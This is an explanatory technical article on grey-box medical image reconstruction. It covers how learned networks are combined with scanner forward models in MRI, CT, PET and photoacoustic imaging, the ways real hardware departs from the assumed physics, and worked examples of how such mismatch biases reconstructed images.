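# Reliability of grey-box medical imaging models when the assumed physics does not match the scanner

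## What is a grey-box imaging model?

A grey-box imaging model turns a medical scanner's raw data into an image by combining an equation for how the scanner produces its data with a component, usually a neural network, that has learned from examples. The name places it between a white-box model, in which engineers specify every step, and a black-box model, which learns all of its behaviour from data. Most of the research concerns magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and computed tomography (CT), where such models can allow shorter scans or lower doses of radiation. However, the equation describes an idealised scanner, and the real scanners in hospitals differ from it.

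### From raw data to an image

CT and MRI scanners record indirect measurements rather than pictures. In CT, an X-ray tube and a detector turn around the patient and take around 1,000 X-ray projections (Cobo, Corral Fontecha et al., *Physical foundations for trustworthy medical imaging*, 2025). Each detector reading, after a logarithm, gives the total X-ray absorption along one line through the body. The readings, stacked by angle, form a sinogram, in which a small dense object appears as a wavy curve. MRI data look even less like anatomy. The scanner uses magnetic field gradients to measure spatial frequencies, which describe how strongly the body's signal varies at each scale and in each direction. These measurements make up k-space, and each one combines signal from the whole scanned region.

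Computing the raw data from a known object is easy. Reconstruction is the inverse problem of computing the object from the data. When the data are complete and clean, direct formulas work well. MRI can use an inverse Fourier transform, and CT can use filtered backprojection, which sharpens each projection and then smears it back across the image along the lines it came from. But when a scan collects less data to save time or lower the dose, such as only a quarter of k-space or 40 projections, many different images fit the same data. A problem is ill-posed if it has many solutions like this, or if a tiny change in the data produces a large change in the image.

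The standard notation is

y = Ax + noise

Here x is the unknown image, as a list of pixel values, and y is the list of measurements. A is the forward model, the matrix that converts an image into the data the scanner should produce, and the noise term covers random fluctuation in the measurements. In CT, each row of A lists how much each pixel contributes to one ray. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (Çukur, Dar and colleagues, 2025) describes A for MRI as three steps. It multiplies the image by each receiver coil's sensitivity map, takes the Fourier transform, and keeps only the k-space points that the scanner measured. The sensitivity map gives how strongly the coil picks up signal from each position.

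The forward model A is always an approximation. McCann and Unser (2019) give two MRI models in *Biomedical Image Reconstruction*, one without the coil map and a more accurate one with it. They describe the real measurement process as "impossible to perfectly characterize or simulate".

The residual of a reconstructed image x̂ is y − Ax̂, the part of the data that the image does not explain. An image with a small residual fits the data but may still be wrong. Suppose a single ray crosses two pixels and the detector reads their sum. If the true values are 8 and 2, the reading is 10. The pairs (5, 5) and (2, 8) also give 10, so all three images have a residual of zero. Adding an amount to one pixel and subtracting it from the other never changes the reading. The null space of A is the set of all such undetectable changes.

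In real problems the null space is very large. Maier, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Risk Estimator for Known Operator Learning*, reconstructed CT images of 256 × 256 pixels from 90 projections on a 256-element detector. This gives 65,536 unknowns and 23,040 readings, so there are at least 42,496 independent ways to change the image without changing the predicted data. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, call objects in the null space "invisible" to the system. They extend the idea to components that affect the data so weakly that they cannot be recovered stably in the presence of noise.

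The method chooses among the images that fit the measurement by using a prior, which is its set of assumptions about plausible images before it sees the measurement. Older methods used hand-written priors such as total variation, which favours flat patches with few edges. Grey-box methods learn their priors, mostly from earlier images. A prior that is wrong for the patient can cause a hallucination, which adds a plausible structure that the patient does not have or removes one that the patient does have.

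### One iteration, step by step

Many grey-box methods alternate between the physics and the prior. One full iteration, in a form that Vo and Tachella (2026), in *Efficient Unrolled Networks for Large-Scale 3D Inverse Problems*, use, looks like this:

Data consistency: z_k = x_k − η Aᵀ(A x_k − y)

Learned step: x_{k+1} = D(z_k)

The first line computes A x_k, the data predicted from the current image x_k. It subtracts the real measurements, then uses Aᵀ, the transpose of A, to map the difference back into the image. In CT, this spreads each ray's error over the pixels the ray crossed. The step size η sets how much the image changes. In the second line, the network D removes features unlike those in its training images.

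In the two-pixel example, one data-consistency step from (0, 0) with η = ½ gives (5, 5). The residual is now zero, so further data-consistency steps don't change the image. Only D can move it to (8, 2), if bright pixels next to dark ones were common in the training images, and D could just as well move it to (2, 8).

Each iteration uses A twice, once to predict the data and once, transposed, to map the error back to an image. The first image x₀ usually depends on A too, since it is either Aᵀy or an approximate inverse of A applied to y. The formula for D does not contain A.

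### Ways of joining physics to learning

An unrolled network fixes the number of iterations in advance, treats each one as a layer, and trains the whole chain on pairs of raw data and good images. D therefore adapts to the errors that this particular A leaves behind, so A shapes the network's weights as well as the reconstruction. In *Learned reconstruction methods with convergence guarantees*, Mukherjee, Hauptmann and colleagues (2022) warn that such a network generally does not inherit the guarantees of the algorithm it copies. They explain that unrolling is only a way of choosing an architecture, and that training with a squared-error loss pushes the output towards the average of the images that could have produced the data. Unrolled networks also differ in how closely they fit the measurements. Some recent ones work on learned features instead of images, and Ilıcak, Imre and colleagues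 (2026), in *Deep Unrolled Networks in Representation Space Applied to MRI Reconstruction*, criticise these for enforcing data consistency only heuristically.

Plug-and-play methods use a separately trained denoiser as D. Because the denoiser is trained without A, a user can switch to another scanner's forward model without retraining. According to Vo and Tachella, these methods tend to be unstable and typically have a larger error than unrolled networks.

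Diffusion reconstruction starts from an image of pure noise and removes the noise in many small learned steps, with a data-consistency correction between them. The strength of that correction is chosen by judgement and tuning. In *DM4CT*, a benchmark of ten diffusion methods for CT, Shi, Pelt and Batenburg (2026) found that a method which only nudged the image towards the data left more content from the learned prior in the null space than one which solved the data-consistency problem at intermediate steps. However, the stricter method could fit the noise when the data were noisy.

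A looser option puts the physics in the training loss, which penalizes the network whenever its output violates the physical model. After training, the penalty no longer applies. *Known Operator Learning and Hybrid Machine Learning in Medical Imaging* (Maier, Köstler and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a major disadvantage, because nothing then guarantees a physically plausible result on a new scan.

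Known operator learning instead builds the physics into the network as fixed layers. Filtered backprojection suits this well because it can be written as the network ReLU(AᵀKWy), where W weights the detector readings y, K is the sharpening filter, Aᵀ smears the filtered projections back across the image, and ReLU sets negative pixels to zero. Training adjusts only W.

All of these differ from using a network only for post-processing, where a direct formula makes a rough image and a network cleans it up. This approach uses A only in the formula, and no later step compares the cleaned image with the measurements. Vo and Tachella note that the result may disagree with the data, and that the approach works poorly when acquisition settings vary.

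Post-processing networks nevertheless score well. The two usual scores, PSNR and SSIM, both need a reference image. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, expresses the average squared pixel error on a logarithmic scale, where 10 decibels more means a tenfold smaller squared error. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical images. In the benchmark of Shi and colleagues, a post-processing network reached a PSNR of 30.37 decibels on simulated patient scans with 80 noisy projections, while the best diffusion method reached 28.90. The diffusion images tended to contain fine, realistic detail that could be wrong, while the post-processing network gave smoother images that had lost detail. PSNR tends to be higher for smoother images, but they might not be better for a radiologist looking for a small lesion.

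### The case for building physics in, and Sutton's objection

The practical argument for grey-box models is that the network doesn't need training data to learn physics that is already known. Maier and colleagues tested this by comparing the filtered-backprojection network above with a single dense matrix that learns the entire mapping from readings to pixels. For 256 × 256 images, the network has about 23,000 free parameters and the matrix has about 1.5 billion. The network approached its best accuracy with roughly a tenth as many training samples. Their theory explains this difference by showing that errors add up over the learned layers, while a fixed operator adds no error if it is correct.

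The advantage has limits even when the physics is right. At 128 × 128 pixels, the dense matrix had caught up by 2,048 training samples, and its lowest squared error was about a quarter smaller. At 256 × 256, it was still behind after using all the available samples. A dense matrix is also a weak baseline. *Physics-Informed Deep Unrolled Network for Portable MR Image Reconstruction* (2025) provides a fairer comparison. Two standard image networks, a U-Net and a vision transformer, did worse than unrolled networks despite having more parameters. Those data were emulated, so the result provides little evidence about a real scanner that departs from the model. The X-ray experiment in *Precision Learning* (2017) raised SSIM from 54.1 to 88.4 percent by building in more prior knowledge.

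One argument against these hybrid models comes from the history of AI. In their 2021 review, Maier and colleagues report the argument that progress in machine learning stalls whenever compute or data run short, that engineers then fill the gap with theory and heuristics, and that general methods make these hybrids obsolete once more compute arrives. They write that the computer scientist Richard Sutton therefore demands an end to research on hybrids.

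That claim is stronger than Sutton's. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) never mentions hybrids or medical imaging. Its examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and it mainly criticises the habit of building in "how we think we think", which hardly describes the geometry of an X-ray beam. Sutton also allows that human knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other, but in practice they tend to". But he lists space and symmetries among the things that researchers should stop building in, so the worry does apply to imaging. The dense matrix that overtook its rival at 128 × 128 is a small example of the pattern.

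Maier and colleagues reply that computing in medicine should provide insight as well as accuracy, and that an approximate model can still be useful. Two further points seem more important to me.

 

Hybrid models can also benefit from more compute. The unrolled MRI network in *SDUM* (2025) kept improving as its designers added iterations and training data. Medical data are also harder to accumulate than games of Go, which a program can generate by playing against itself. Shi and colleagues list privacy, cost and experimental limits among the reasons CT datasets stay small. A developer can simulate more scans, but the simulation needs a forward model, so a black box trained on simulated data still relies on the same assumed physics.

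### Four kinds of error

A bad reconstruction can have causes other than an error in A. Physics mismatch is a difference between the forward model in the software and the process that produced the data. In *Towards reconstructing experimental sparse-view X-ray CT data with diffusion models* (2026), researchers scanned a phantom (a manufactured test object) with three fine holes. The reconstruction from real data put the holes in slightly the wrong places. The researchers attribute this to the method distorting the object to satisfy data consistency under the wrong physics.

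Distribution shift is a difference between the training cases and the test cases, and it can occur even with a perfect forward model. *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT* (2026) applied a prior learned from CT slices, without retuning, to 20 artificial images made of ellipses, rectangles and stripe or checker patterns. At a quarter of the normal dose, the prior went from suppressing false blobs to adding a few per image, compared with a reconstruction with no prior. The test images were deliberately unlike anatomy, so the count is weak evidence of how the prior would perform on a new patient group.

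Random noise changes from one scan to the next. A low-dose CT image is grainy because the scan sends fewer X-ray photons through the body. Averaging repeated scans would reduce this graininess, but it would not remove the error from a misplaced detector, which is the same in every scan. Noise and mismatched physics are harder to separate when a method assumes the wrong statistics for the noise. In the benchmark of Shi and colleagues, one diffusion method that assumes Gaussian noise scored 31.43 decibels on 40 clean projections but only 19.41 on 80 projections with the photon-counting noise typical of X-rays.

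An adversarial perturbation is a small disturbance chosen to do the most damage. Mukherjee and colleagues define a method's adversarial robustness by the largest change in the image that any disturbance below a given size can cause. They cite tests on knee MRI scans in which learned methods withstood large adversarial perturbations better than total variation did. Such tests add the disturbance to y and leave A correct, so a good result is not evidence that a method is robust to a wrong A.

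Real comparisons seldom isolate one of the four. A second hospital has both a different scanner and different patients, and either could cause a fall in PSNR there. Even a map of the differences between the reconstruction and the true object may not identify the cause, since Bhadra and colleagues point out that errors from a wrong system matrix and errors from a wrong prior can appear in it together.

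## Where do real scanners depart from the assumed physics?

A forward model has several terms, and each can be wrong on its own. An MRI reconstruction may use the right coil maps and the wrong magnetic field, and a CT reconstruction may use the right geometry and the wrong X-ray spectrum. Some of these errors shift tissue in the image by a fraction of a pixel, and some by two centimetres.

### MRI

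An MRI scanner locates signal by its frequency. Hydrogen nuclei in a magnetic field precess, or wobble, at 42.58 MHz for every tesla of field strength. The scanner adds a gradient, a field that should rise in a straight line across the body, so that frequency indicates position. With a uniform main field and perfect gradients, the signal in receiver coil c at time t is

s_c(t) = ∫ m(r) S_c(r) exp[−i2π k(t)·r] dr

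Here m(r) is the image at position r, S_c is the coil sensitivity map, and k(t) is the point in k-space that the gradients have reached. Real main fields are uneven. If the local frequency is off by Δf(r) hertz, the signal becomes

s_c(t) = ∫ m(r) S_c(r) exp[−i2π (k(t)·r + Δf(r) t)] dr

The prostate-imaging paper *Model‐based reconstruction framework for correction of signal pile‐up and geometric distortions* uses a discrete version of this equation. A reconstruction without the Δf term attributes the extra phase to the gradients and so puts the signal in the wrong place.

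The size of the shift follows from the exponent. While the scanner reads out a line along x with a gradient of strength G, k_x equals γGt, where γ is 42.58 MHz per tesla. The exponent then contains γGt(x + Δf/(γG)), so tissue at x appears at x + Δf/(γG). One pixel of width w covers a frequency range of γGw, called the bandwidth per pixel, so the shift in pixels is Δf divided by this bandwidth.

Air in the rectum can change the nearby field by up to 10 parts per million, according to *Systematisation of spatial uncertainties*, a study of prostate radiotherapy. At 1.5 tesla the nuclei precess at 63.9 MHz, so a change of 10 parts per million shifts their frequency by 639 Hz. At the study's bandwidth of 592 Hz per pixel, this displaces the tissue in the image by 1.08 pixels. At 150 Hz per pixel, the displacement would be 4.3 pixels. Narrow bandwidths are still common because they let in less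 noise.

Metal implants cause much larger errors. *Artifacts in cardiac T1 and T2 mapping techniques* reports frequency shifts of 2 to 6 kHz at 5 to 10 cm from an implant, which displace the signal by 3 to 10 pixels at 592 Hz per pixel. Close to the metal, the field also changes steeply from one pixel to the next, so signal from several places can land on one bright spot while other areas go dark. *Managing hardware-related metal artifacts in MRI* lists these effects along with distortion and the failure of fat suppression, which relies on fat having a known frequency.

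The gradients also have errors. Under Maxwell's equations, no coil can produce a field that rises perfectly linearly over a large volume, and the deviation grows with distance from the isocentre, the centre of the gradient coils. *ReCoFlow-MRI* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes this deviation in the forward model by replacing k(t)·r with k(t)·(r + Δr(r)), where Δr(r) is the displacement at each position. Unlike a shift caused by the main field, this displacement does not change with the bandwidth.

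*Assessment of MRI image distortion based on 6 consecutive years* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) measured distortion on 14 hospital scanners using phantoms with markers at known positions. On 13 of them, with the manufacturer's 3D correction on, the average error was 0.44 mm within 100 mm of the isocentre, a region about the size of a head. Within 200 mm, the average was 0.84 mm and the largest error on any of the 13 was 5.03 mm. The other scanner was old and probably lacked 3D correction software, and its errors reached 24 mm. The correction was off by default on both makes in the study, and Lu and colleagues warn that most users could not tell from a patient's images whether it was on.

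Most commercial scanners correct this distortion after reconstruction, by moving pixels. A grey-box method that starts from raw k-space and uses the plain Fourier model will therefore produce a warped image unless its developers add the correction. PSNR won't reveal the problem if the reference image comes from the same plain model, because both images then have the same warp.

Errors in k(t) arise when the gradients run late or follow the wrong waveform. Herrmann, Krämer and Reichenbach (2016), in *Time Efficient 3D Radial UTE Sampling with Fully Automatic Delay Compensation*, found a delay of 5.1 microseconds, about two and a half samples, between gradient and sampling on a clinical 3-tesla scanner. They used a radial scan, which reads k-space along spokes from the centre, and without a correction the phantom image was shifted and blurred and had holes in it. One axis needed a further 0.75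 microseconds of correction, and they concluded that the timing must be precise to better than 1 microsecond. In *Simultaneous Measurement of Perfusion and T2\* in Calf Muscle at 7T*, uncorrected shifts of 0.6 to 0.7 of a sample made two vials disappear from a phantom image, with no learned prior involved.

Ordinary Cartesian scans, which read k-space in parallel lines, are much less sensitive to delays. A constant delay shifts every line by the same amount, which mostly changes the image's phase rather than its brightness.

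Fast-changing gradients also induce eddy currents in nearby metal, which produce unwanted fields. Shah, Abraham and colleagues (2026) explain in *FESTiVE* that manufacturers cancel most of these fields with shielding and with pre-emphasis, which alters the gradient waveform in advance to offset the expected error. But those corrections rely on a simple, unchanging response, so they miss effects such as heating and a drop in amplifier output. On a whole-body scanner, the remaining error caused moderate blurring and ringing in a spiral scan. It was much worse on a head-only scanner whose gradients changed more than four times as fast. There, no adjustment to k(t) could represent how the error varied across the head, so the model needed an extra phase term that varied in both space and time.

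The standard equation also leaves out signal decay during the readout. By time t, the signal has shrunk by a factor of exp(−t/T2*), where T2* is a decay time that depends on the tissue and how uniform the magnetic field is. If T2* is 50 ms, 39 percent of the signal is left at the end of the 47 ms spiral that Shah and colleagues used on the whole-body scanner. A spiral that starts at the centre of k-space samples the fine detail last, when the signal is weakest, so the decay blurs the image.

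Coil sensitivity errors matter most in accelerated scans, which use the differences between coils to separate overlapping pixels. Suppose pixels of brightness 8 and 2 overlap. Coil 1 has sensitivities of 1 and 0.5 to them, and coil 2 has 0.5 and 1, so the coils read 9 and 6. If the sensitivity map gives coil 1's sensitivity to the dim pixel as 0.6, the software gets 7.71 and 2.14 with zero residual. Some of the bright pixel has leaked into the dim one. In a full image, this leakage appears as a faint copy of the anatomy in the wrong place. The map error has no single typical size because it depends on the coil, the quality of the calibration scan and any movement since then.

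Motion violates the assumption that the scanner measured one fixed image. Even young, motivated volunteers move their heads by 1 to 2 mm and turn them by 1 to 2 degrees during long scans, according to *Prediction of motion induced magnetic fields for human brain MRI*. When the head turns by 2 degrees, tissue 80 mm from the axis moves 2.8 mm. Motion usually causes blurring and ghost copies in the image. It also makes other terms in the model wrong, because the field disturbance from the air-filled sinuses moves with the head, and the head's position relative to the coils changes.

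### CT

The logarithm that turns a CT reading into total absorption along a ray is exact only for X-rays of a single energy. Beer's law gives the reading as p = I₀e^(−g), where I₀ is the reading with nothing in the beam and g is the total absorption, so −ln(p/I₀) = g. Hospital X-ray tubes emit a range of energies, however. Iskender and Bresler (2021), in *Scatter Correction in X-Ray CT by Physics-Inspired Deep Learning*, write the reading in that case as

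p = I₀ ∫ c(E) e^(−g_E) dE

where c(E) is the share of the detected signal at energy E, and g_E is the absorption at that energy. A logarithm cannot undo a sum of different exponentials.

As a simple example, suppose a beam has only two energies, which contribute equally, and a material absorbs 0.4 per centimetre at one energy and 0.2 at the other.

| Thickness | Log signal if it stayed proportional to thickness | Actual log signal |
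|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.295 | 0.295 |
| 10 cm | 2.95 | 2.57 |
| 20 cm | 5.90 | 4.67 |

The material removes the easily absorbed photons first, so the remaining beam is more penetrating, or "harder", and each further centimetre absorbs a smaller share of it. This beam hardening makes the middle of a uniform object look less dense than its edge, an effect called cupping. It can also produce dark bands between dense bones.

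Scatter adds photons that reach the detector from the wrong direction. Iskender and Bresler write the total reading as τ = p + s, where the scatter s depends nonlinearly on the whole object, so no fixed matrix A can include it. Scatter distorts the log signal most where little of the direct beam gets through. Scatter equal to 1 percent of I₀ lowers the log signal from 0.69 to 0.67 on a ray that delivers 50 percent of I₀, but from 4.61 to 3.91 on a ray that delivers 1 percent. In the image, scatter causes streaks, shading, cupping and a loss of contrast.

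Geometric misalignment makes the rows of A describe the wrong rays. *Geometry Calibration in Tomography with a Differentiable Ray-Based Model* (Haouchat, Boquet-Pujadas and colleagues, 2026) lists imprecise motors, vibration, a misaligned rotation axis and an unstable focal spot (the point in the tube that emits the X-rays) as causes, and notes that the problem grows as resolution gets finer. Its micro-CT scan of sand magnified the sample about eight times onto detector pixels 0.127 mm wide, so moving the sample sideways by 0.016 mm would shift its projection by a whole pixel. A clinical CT scanner can tolerate much more, because its detector elements cover roughly half a millimetre at the rotation axis. The paper's real examples are sand, a walnut, bone and a battery particle, so they show that misalignment causes errors, but not how large those errors are in hospitals.

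Detector response can drift too. If one element becomes 1 percent too sensitive, every log reading from it is too low by about 0.01. This is small compared with the absorption of a whole body, but the error repeats at every angle and produces a ring in the image. Photon-counting detectors, which register photons one at a time, also have a problem that Cobo and colleagues call charge sharing. The charge from one photon spreads over neighbouring elements, so the detector can record it as several weaker photons.

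### PET

Positron emission tomography (PET) images a radioactive tracer inside the body. Each decay sends out two photons in nearly opposite directions, and the scanner counts the pairs that arrive together along each line. The expected count on line i is

y_i = a_i (Px)_i + background

where (Px)_i is the total tracer along the line and a_i is the fraction of pairs that get out of the body. The scanner computes a_i from an attenuation map, which normally comes from a CT or MRI scan of the same patient.

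Errors in a_i change the measured amount of tracer. Each centimetre of water removes about 9.2 percent of these photons. If the map shows 2 cm of soft tissue as air, the software undercorrects, and the measured tracer along that line is about 17 percent too low. Metal can have this effect in PET/MRI machines, because it leaves a signal void in the MRI scan. *Radon-Guided Wavelet-Domain Attention U-Net for Periodic Artifact Suppression in Brain MRI* notes that such voids complicate the attenuation map and can bias the PET values substantially. A correct map also causes errors if it is in the wrong position. A CT scan may capture the chest during one breath-hold, while PET collects counts over minutes of breathing, so the edge of the liver can be in different places in the two scans.

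Detector positions also matter, because each block of detectors defines many lines of response. When Haouchat and colleagues displaced eight detector blocks in a simulated PET scanner by random amounts of around two detector elements, the reconstruction got visibly worse.

### Ultrasound and photoacoustic imaging

Ultrasound scanners send sound into the body and time the echoes. Photoacoustic scanners send in a short pulse of laser light, which slightly heats blood and other absorbing tissue, making it expand and emit sound. Both convert arrival time to distance by assuming a speed of sound, usually a single value near 1,540 metres per second. Sound travels more slowly in fat, at about 1,450 metres per second, so a target behind 40 mm of fat would appear at 42.5 mm. When detectors record sound from several sides, the target appears at a slightly different point for each detector and looks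 blurred or split in two.

Rietberg, Gröhl and colleagues (2025), in *Artifacts in photoacoustic imaging*, simulated an otherwise ideal scanner and broke one assumption at a time, so that each artefact could be traced to its cause. Reconstruction commonly assumes that sound speed and density are the same everywhere, that tissue absorbs no sound, and that detectors respond equally to all directions and frequencies. Real detectors respond to a limited range of directions and frequencies. If a detector misses low frequencies, a large vessel tends to appear as an outline with an empty middle.

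Photoacoustic imaging has a source of error that ordinary ultrasound does not. Its signal is proportional to absorption multiplied by the light that reaches the tissue, and that light fades with depth. Rietberg and colleagues found that deep vessels were barely visible in their simulation even though the sound model was correct, and they report that this fading affects nearly all photoacoustic images. A common remedy is to brighten the deeper parts of the image, but this also brightens the noise.

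### Which errors calibration removes

Fixed errors stay the same from one scan to the next, so one good measurement can correct many patients' scans. Drifting errors change with time or temperature, and patient-dependent errors come from the body being scanned.

| Type | Examples | Routine calibration | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Gradient nonlinearity, constant timing delays, position of detector blocks | A phantom scan or factory map | Error far from the centre, or all of it if the correction is off |
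| Drifting | Main field strength, gradient response as it heats, CT detector sensitivity | Frequency check before an MRI scan, CT scan of empty air, regular service | Whatever has changed since the last check |
| Patient-dependent | Field near air or metal, motion, beam hardening, scatter, PET attenuation, sound speed | MRI shimming and coil calibration, CT corrections based on water, a new PET attenuation map | Abrupt local changes, later movement, tissue unlike the assumed material |

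Gradient nonlinearity is a property of the scanner, but its effect on a patient depends on where the patient lies, according to *Quality requirements for MRI simulation in cranial stereotactic radiotherapy*. Changes to the scanner can also alter the distortion. Lu and colleagues found distortion stable over six years on the scanners they followed, but after a software upgrade in 2022, one scanner's average error rose to about 2 mm in a head-sized phantom. The hospital stopped using that scanner to plan Gamma Knife radiosurgery, which aims radiation at small targets in the brain, until engineers had fixed it. Lu and colleagues also warn that the standard accreditation test can miss large distortions because its phantom has fewer markers.

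The main field of a hospital magnet usually drifts slowly. Over 31 months, *Creating a clinical platform for carbon‐13 studies* measured a drift of 0.36 Hz per day in the carbon signal, although the scanner's specification allowed up to 0.1 parts per million per hour, or about 13 Hz per hour for hydrogen at 3 tesla. But *A comparison of static and dynamic ∆B 0 mapping methods* cites reports of drifts of up to 5 Hz per minute at 3 tesla. Drift can have very little effect on position. The largest change in *Per-organ assessment of subject-induced susceptibility distortion for MR-only male pelvis treatment planning* was 16 Hz in about 50 minutes, which moved the image by 0.12 mm.

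Measurements that depend on phase are more sensitive. Velocity mapping uses phase to measure blood flow and should read zero in a stationary phantom. *A multi-center inter-manufacturer study of the temporal stability of phase-contrast velocity mapping* tested scanners from three manufacturers every week for eight weeks, with no relevant service visits. The false velocity drifted by 0.2 cm/s on one and by 0.6 and 0.9 cm/s on the others. The researchers considered 0.6 cm/s significant. Five minutes of heavy gradient use could cause drifts of similar size, which varied between machines of the same type.

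Shimming, which adjusts extra fields to even out the main one, works for smooth variations but often fails near abrupt ones. A calibration for patient-dependent errors stays accurate only if the patient's anatomy stays still afterwards. In the pelvis study, bladder fullness significantly changed the distortion in the prostate and nearby organs in 37 of 42 comparisons. A field map from the start of a long session may therefore be wrong by the end, even if the scanner is stable.

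### Low-field, portable and open-bore machines

Some departures from the assumed physics are smaller in a weak magnet. The field disturbance from an air pocket is proportional to the main field, so a disturbance of 10 parts per million shifts the signal's frequency by 639 Hz at 1.5 tesla but only 21 Hz at 50 millitesla. *MRI at low field* (Ayde, Vornehm and colleagues, 2024) accordingly describes low-field images as less prone to errors near the lungs and implants.

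Many portable scanners use permanent magnets instead of superconducting ones, and Ayde and colleagues report that their fields are less stable in space and time. In *Nexus*, a low-field magnet warmed by less than half a degree during an examination, probably because the room did, and its field fell by 20 microtesla. This shifted the resonance frequency by about 850 Hz, including 112 Hz during a single sequence. The 50-millitesla scanner in *In vivo 3D brain and extremity MRI at 50 mT* drifted by about 800 Hz per hour with a person inside, because of body heat, but hardly at all with a phantom, so a phantom test would have missed the problem. *Nexus* found no such dependence on the subject, so the effect varies between designs.

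Portable scanners also often work without a shielded room, so outside electronics add interference to y that is neither part of Ax nor the random noise that reconstruction methods usually assume. Weaker gradients lengthen the readout, which increases blurring from off-resonance. Gradients also produce small unwanted fields, called concomitant fields, which grow as the main field weakens. For the same gradient, they are about 5.5 times as strong at 0.55 tesla as at 3 tesla. *MaxGIRF* includes them in the forward model for spiral scans at 0.55 tesla.

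But cheap hardware can be easier to model than expensive hardware. In *A Reference System for Open Source Portable Low-Field MRI* (2026), a linear model with one time constant reproduced the measured eddy currents on all three axes with an error below 1 percent. That kind of model fails on the expensive head-only scanners that Shah and colleagues studied, whose gradients are driven much harder.

The opening in an open-bore scanner limits where the gradient windings can go, which makes a linear field harder to achieve. Luo and colleagues scanned a phantom with 3,718 markers on an open-bore MRI-Linac, which combines an MRI scanner with a radiotherapy machine. Before correction, 42 percent of the markers were more than 5 mm out of place, and the worst was out by 24.95 mm. After they measured the displacement with a phantom and included it in the forward model, 98 percent were within 1 mm and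 the worst error was 2.12 mm. Most of the error was therefore large but constant across scans. Their model does not yet include the uneven main field, whose distortion changes with the settings of each scan.

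## How does a wrong physics assumption become a wrong image?

When the forward model is wrong, part of the error stays in the residual and the rest goes into the image. For least squares, the simplest reconstruction method, simple algebra gives the exact split. Grey-box methods are more complicated, but the same error term enters at every data-consistency step.

### The error term

Let A be the forward model in the software and A + E the one that the scanner really follows. The data are then

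y = (A + E)x + noise

Suppose the software somehow had the true image x. Its residual would be

y − Ax = Ex + noise

So the true image no longer fits the data, and some wrong image usually fits better.

Least squares chooses the image x̂ with the smallest squared residual, which satisfies AᵀAx̂ = Aᵀy. If AᵀA has an inverse, substituting for y gives

x̂ = x + A⁺Ex + A⁺(noise), where A⁺ = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

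The part of Ex that some image could have produced under A goes into the reconstructed image as the bias A⁺Ex. The residual, (I − AA⁺)(Ex + noise), contains only the part of Ex and the noise that no image could have produced under A.

If a scan collects too little data for AᵀA to have an inverse, the general pseudoinverse A⁺ gives the same bias term, but x̂ also loses the null-space part of x. The bias has no null-space part, so in least squares, physics mismatch damages the part of the image that the scanner measured, which is also the part people have most reason to trust.

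Even if E is the same for every patient, the data error Ex varies, because x represents the patient. *Electrocardiographic Imaging via Posterior Sampling under Operator Discrepancy* (Buttmann and Lehrmann, 2026) shows how closely this error can follow the signal, using simulations of a technique that computes voltages on the heart's surface from electrodes on the torso. A linear formula based on the predicted signal accounted for 94 percent of the variation in the data error when the assumed model left out the fat under the skin, and 44 percent when it had the wrong electrical conductivity for the lungs. For random noise, the figure would be about zero.

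If the true process is nonlinear, no matrix E can describe the error, so the difference between the real and predicted data replaces Ex. In the beam-hardening example above, this difference was 0.38 for 10 cm of material and 1.23 for 20 cm, so doubling the thickness more than tripled the error.

### A ghost in an empty pixel

Leakage between overlapping pixels in accelerated MRI is easiest to see when one of them is empty. Suppose the true values are 100 on the left and 0 on the right. The software assumes that coil 1 has a sensitivity of 1 to the left pixel and 0.5 to the right, and that coil 2 has 0.5 to the left and 1 to the right. But coil 2's sensitivity to the left pixel is really 0.55.

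The coils therefore read 100 and 55, and the software solves

a + 0.5b = 100

0.5a + b = 55

The answer is a = 96.7 and b = 6.7, so the empty pixel contains a ghost of the bright one. The bias formula gives the same result, since Ex is (0, 5) and A⁺Ex is (−3.3, 6.7).

Both equations hold exactly, so the residual is zero, as it would be for any data with two readings and two unknowns. Adding a third coil, with a sensitivity of 0.7 to both pixels, would leave a residual of about 1.9, which a test might detect. But the image would be (96.2, 6.2), with a ghost almost as bright as before.

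The same faulty map can also give a perfect image. If the left pixel is 0 and the right one is 100, coil 2's wrong sensitivity is multiplied by zero and has no effect. If the left pixel is 200, the ghost doubles to 13.3. A hospital that checked this scanner with one test object could find a large error or none, depending on where the object was bright.

Averaging repeated scans reduces the noise but not the ghost. Random noise with a standard deviation of 5 in each reading produces noise of about 7.5 in the right pixel, enough to hide the ghost in a single scan. Averaging 100 scans reduces the noise to 0.75, but the ghost is still 6.7, about nine times the noise. Averaging over different patients also leaves a bias, equal to the bias for the average patient.

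The size of the ghost also depends on how well the coils separate the pixels. If the assumed sensitivities were (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), the same error of 0.05 would give an image of (76.3, 26.3). These two coils record almost the same thing, so the software has to magnify the small difference between them, which magnifies the error too.

### When closer agreement with the data makes the image worse

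A data-consistency step changes the image by ηAᵀ(y − Ax). At the true image, and without noise, this change equals ηAᵀEx, so the step moves a correct image away from the truth. In the two-coil example with η = 0.4, the residual shrinks at every step while the error in the image grows. Starting from the true image, (100, 0), one step gives (101, 2), five give (99.6, 3.7) and twenty give (97.3, 6.1).

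No real method starts from the true image, so it matters whether the data or the prior is closer to the truth, which can differ between parts of the same image. Any matrix A splits the image into patterns, and each pattern reaches the data multiplied by a strength s, called its singular value. The two-coil example has two patterns: the sum of the pixels, with s = 1.5, and their difference, with s = 0.5. The data error (0, 5) has a component of 3.5 along each. Reconstruction divides by s, so the error becomes 2.4 in the sum and 7.1 in the difference.

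Suppose a method estimates one pattern by giving the data a weight w and the prior a weight 1 − w. If the data-based estimate is typically wrong by d and the prior by q, and the two errors are unrelated, the average squared error is

w²d² + (1 − w)²q²

The typical error in a pattern within the image is smallest when the data get weight w = q²/(q² + d²), where q is the typical error without the data and d is the typical error from the data alone. Software that accounts only for noise of size σ takes d to be σ/s, where s is how strongly the scanner responds to the pattern. With σ = 1, s = 0.5 and q = 5, it sets w to 0.86. But the mismatch adds an error of 7.1 to the pattern, which lowers the best weight to 0.32. The typical error is 6.4 at the software's weight and 4.1 at the best weight. Ignoring the data for this pattern would give 5, so the software's estimate is worse than one made without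 the measurement.

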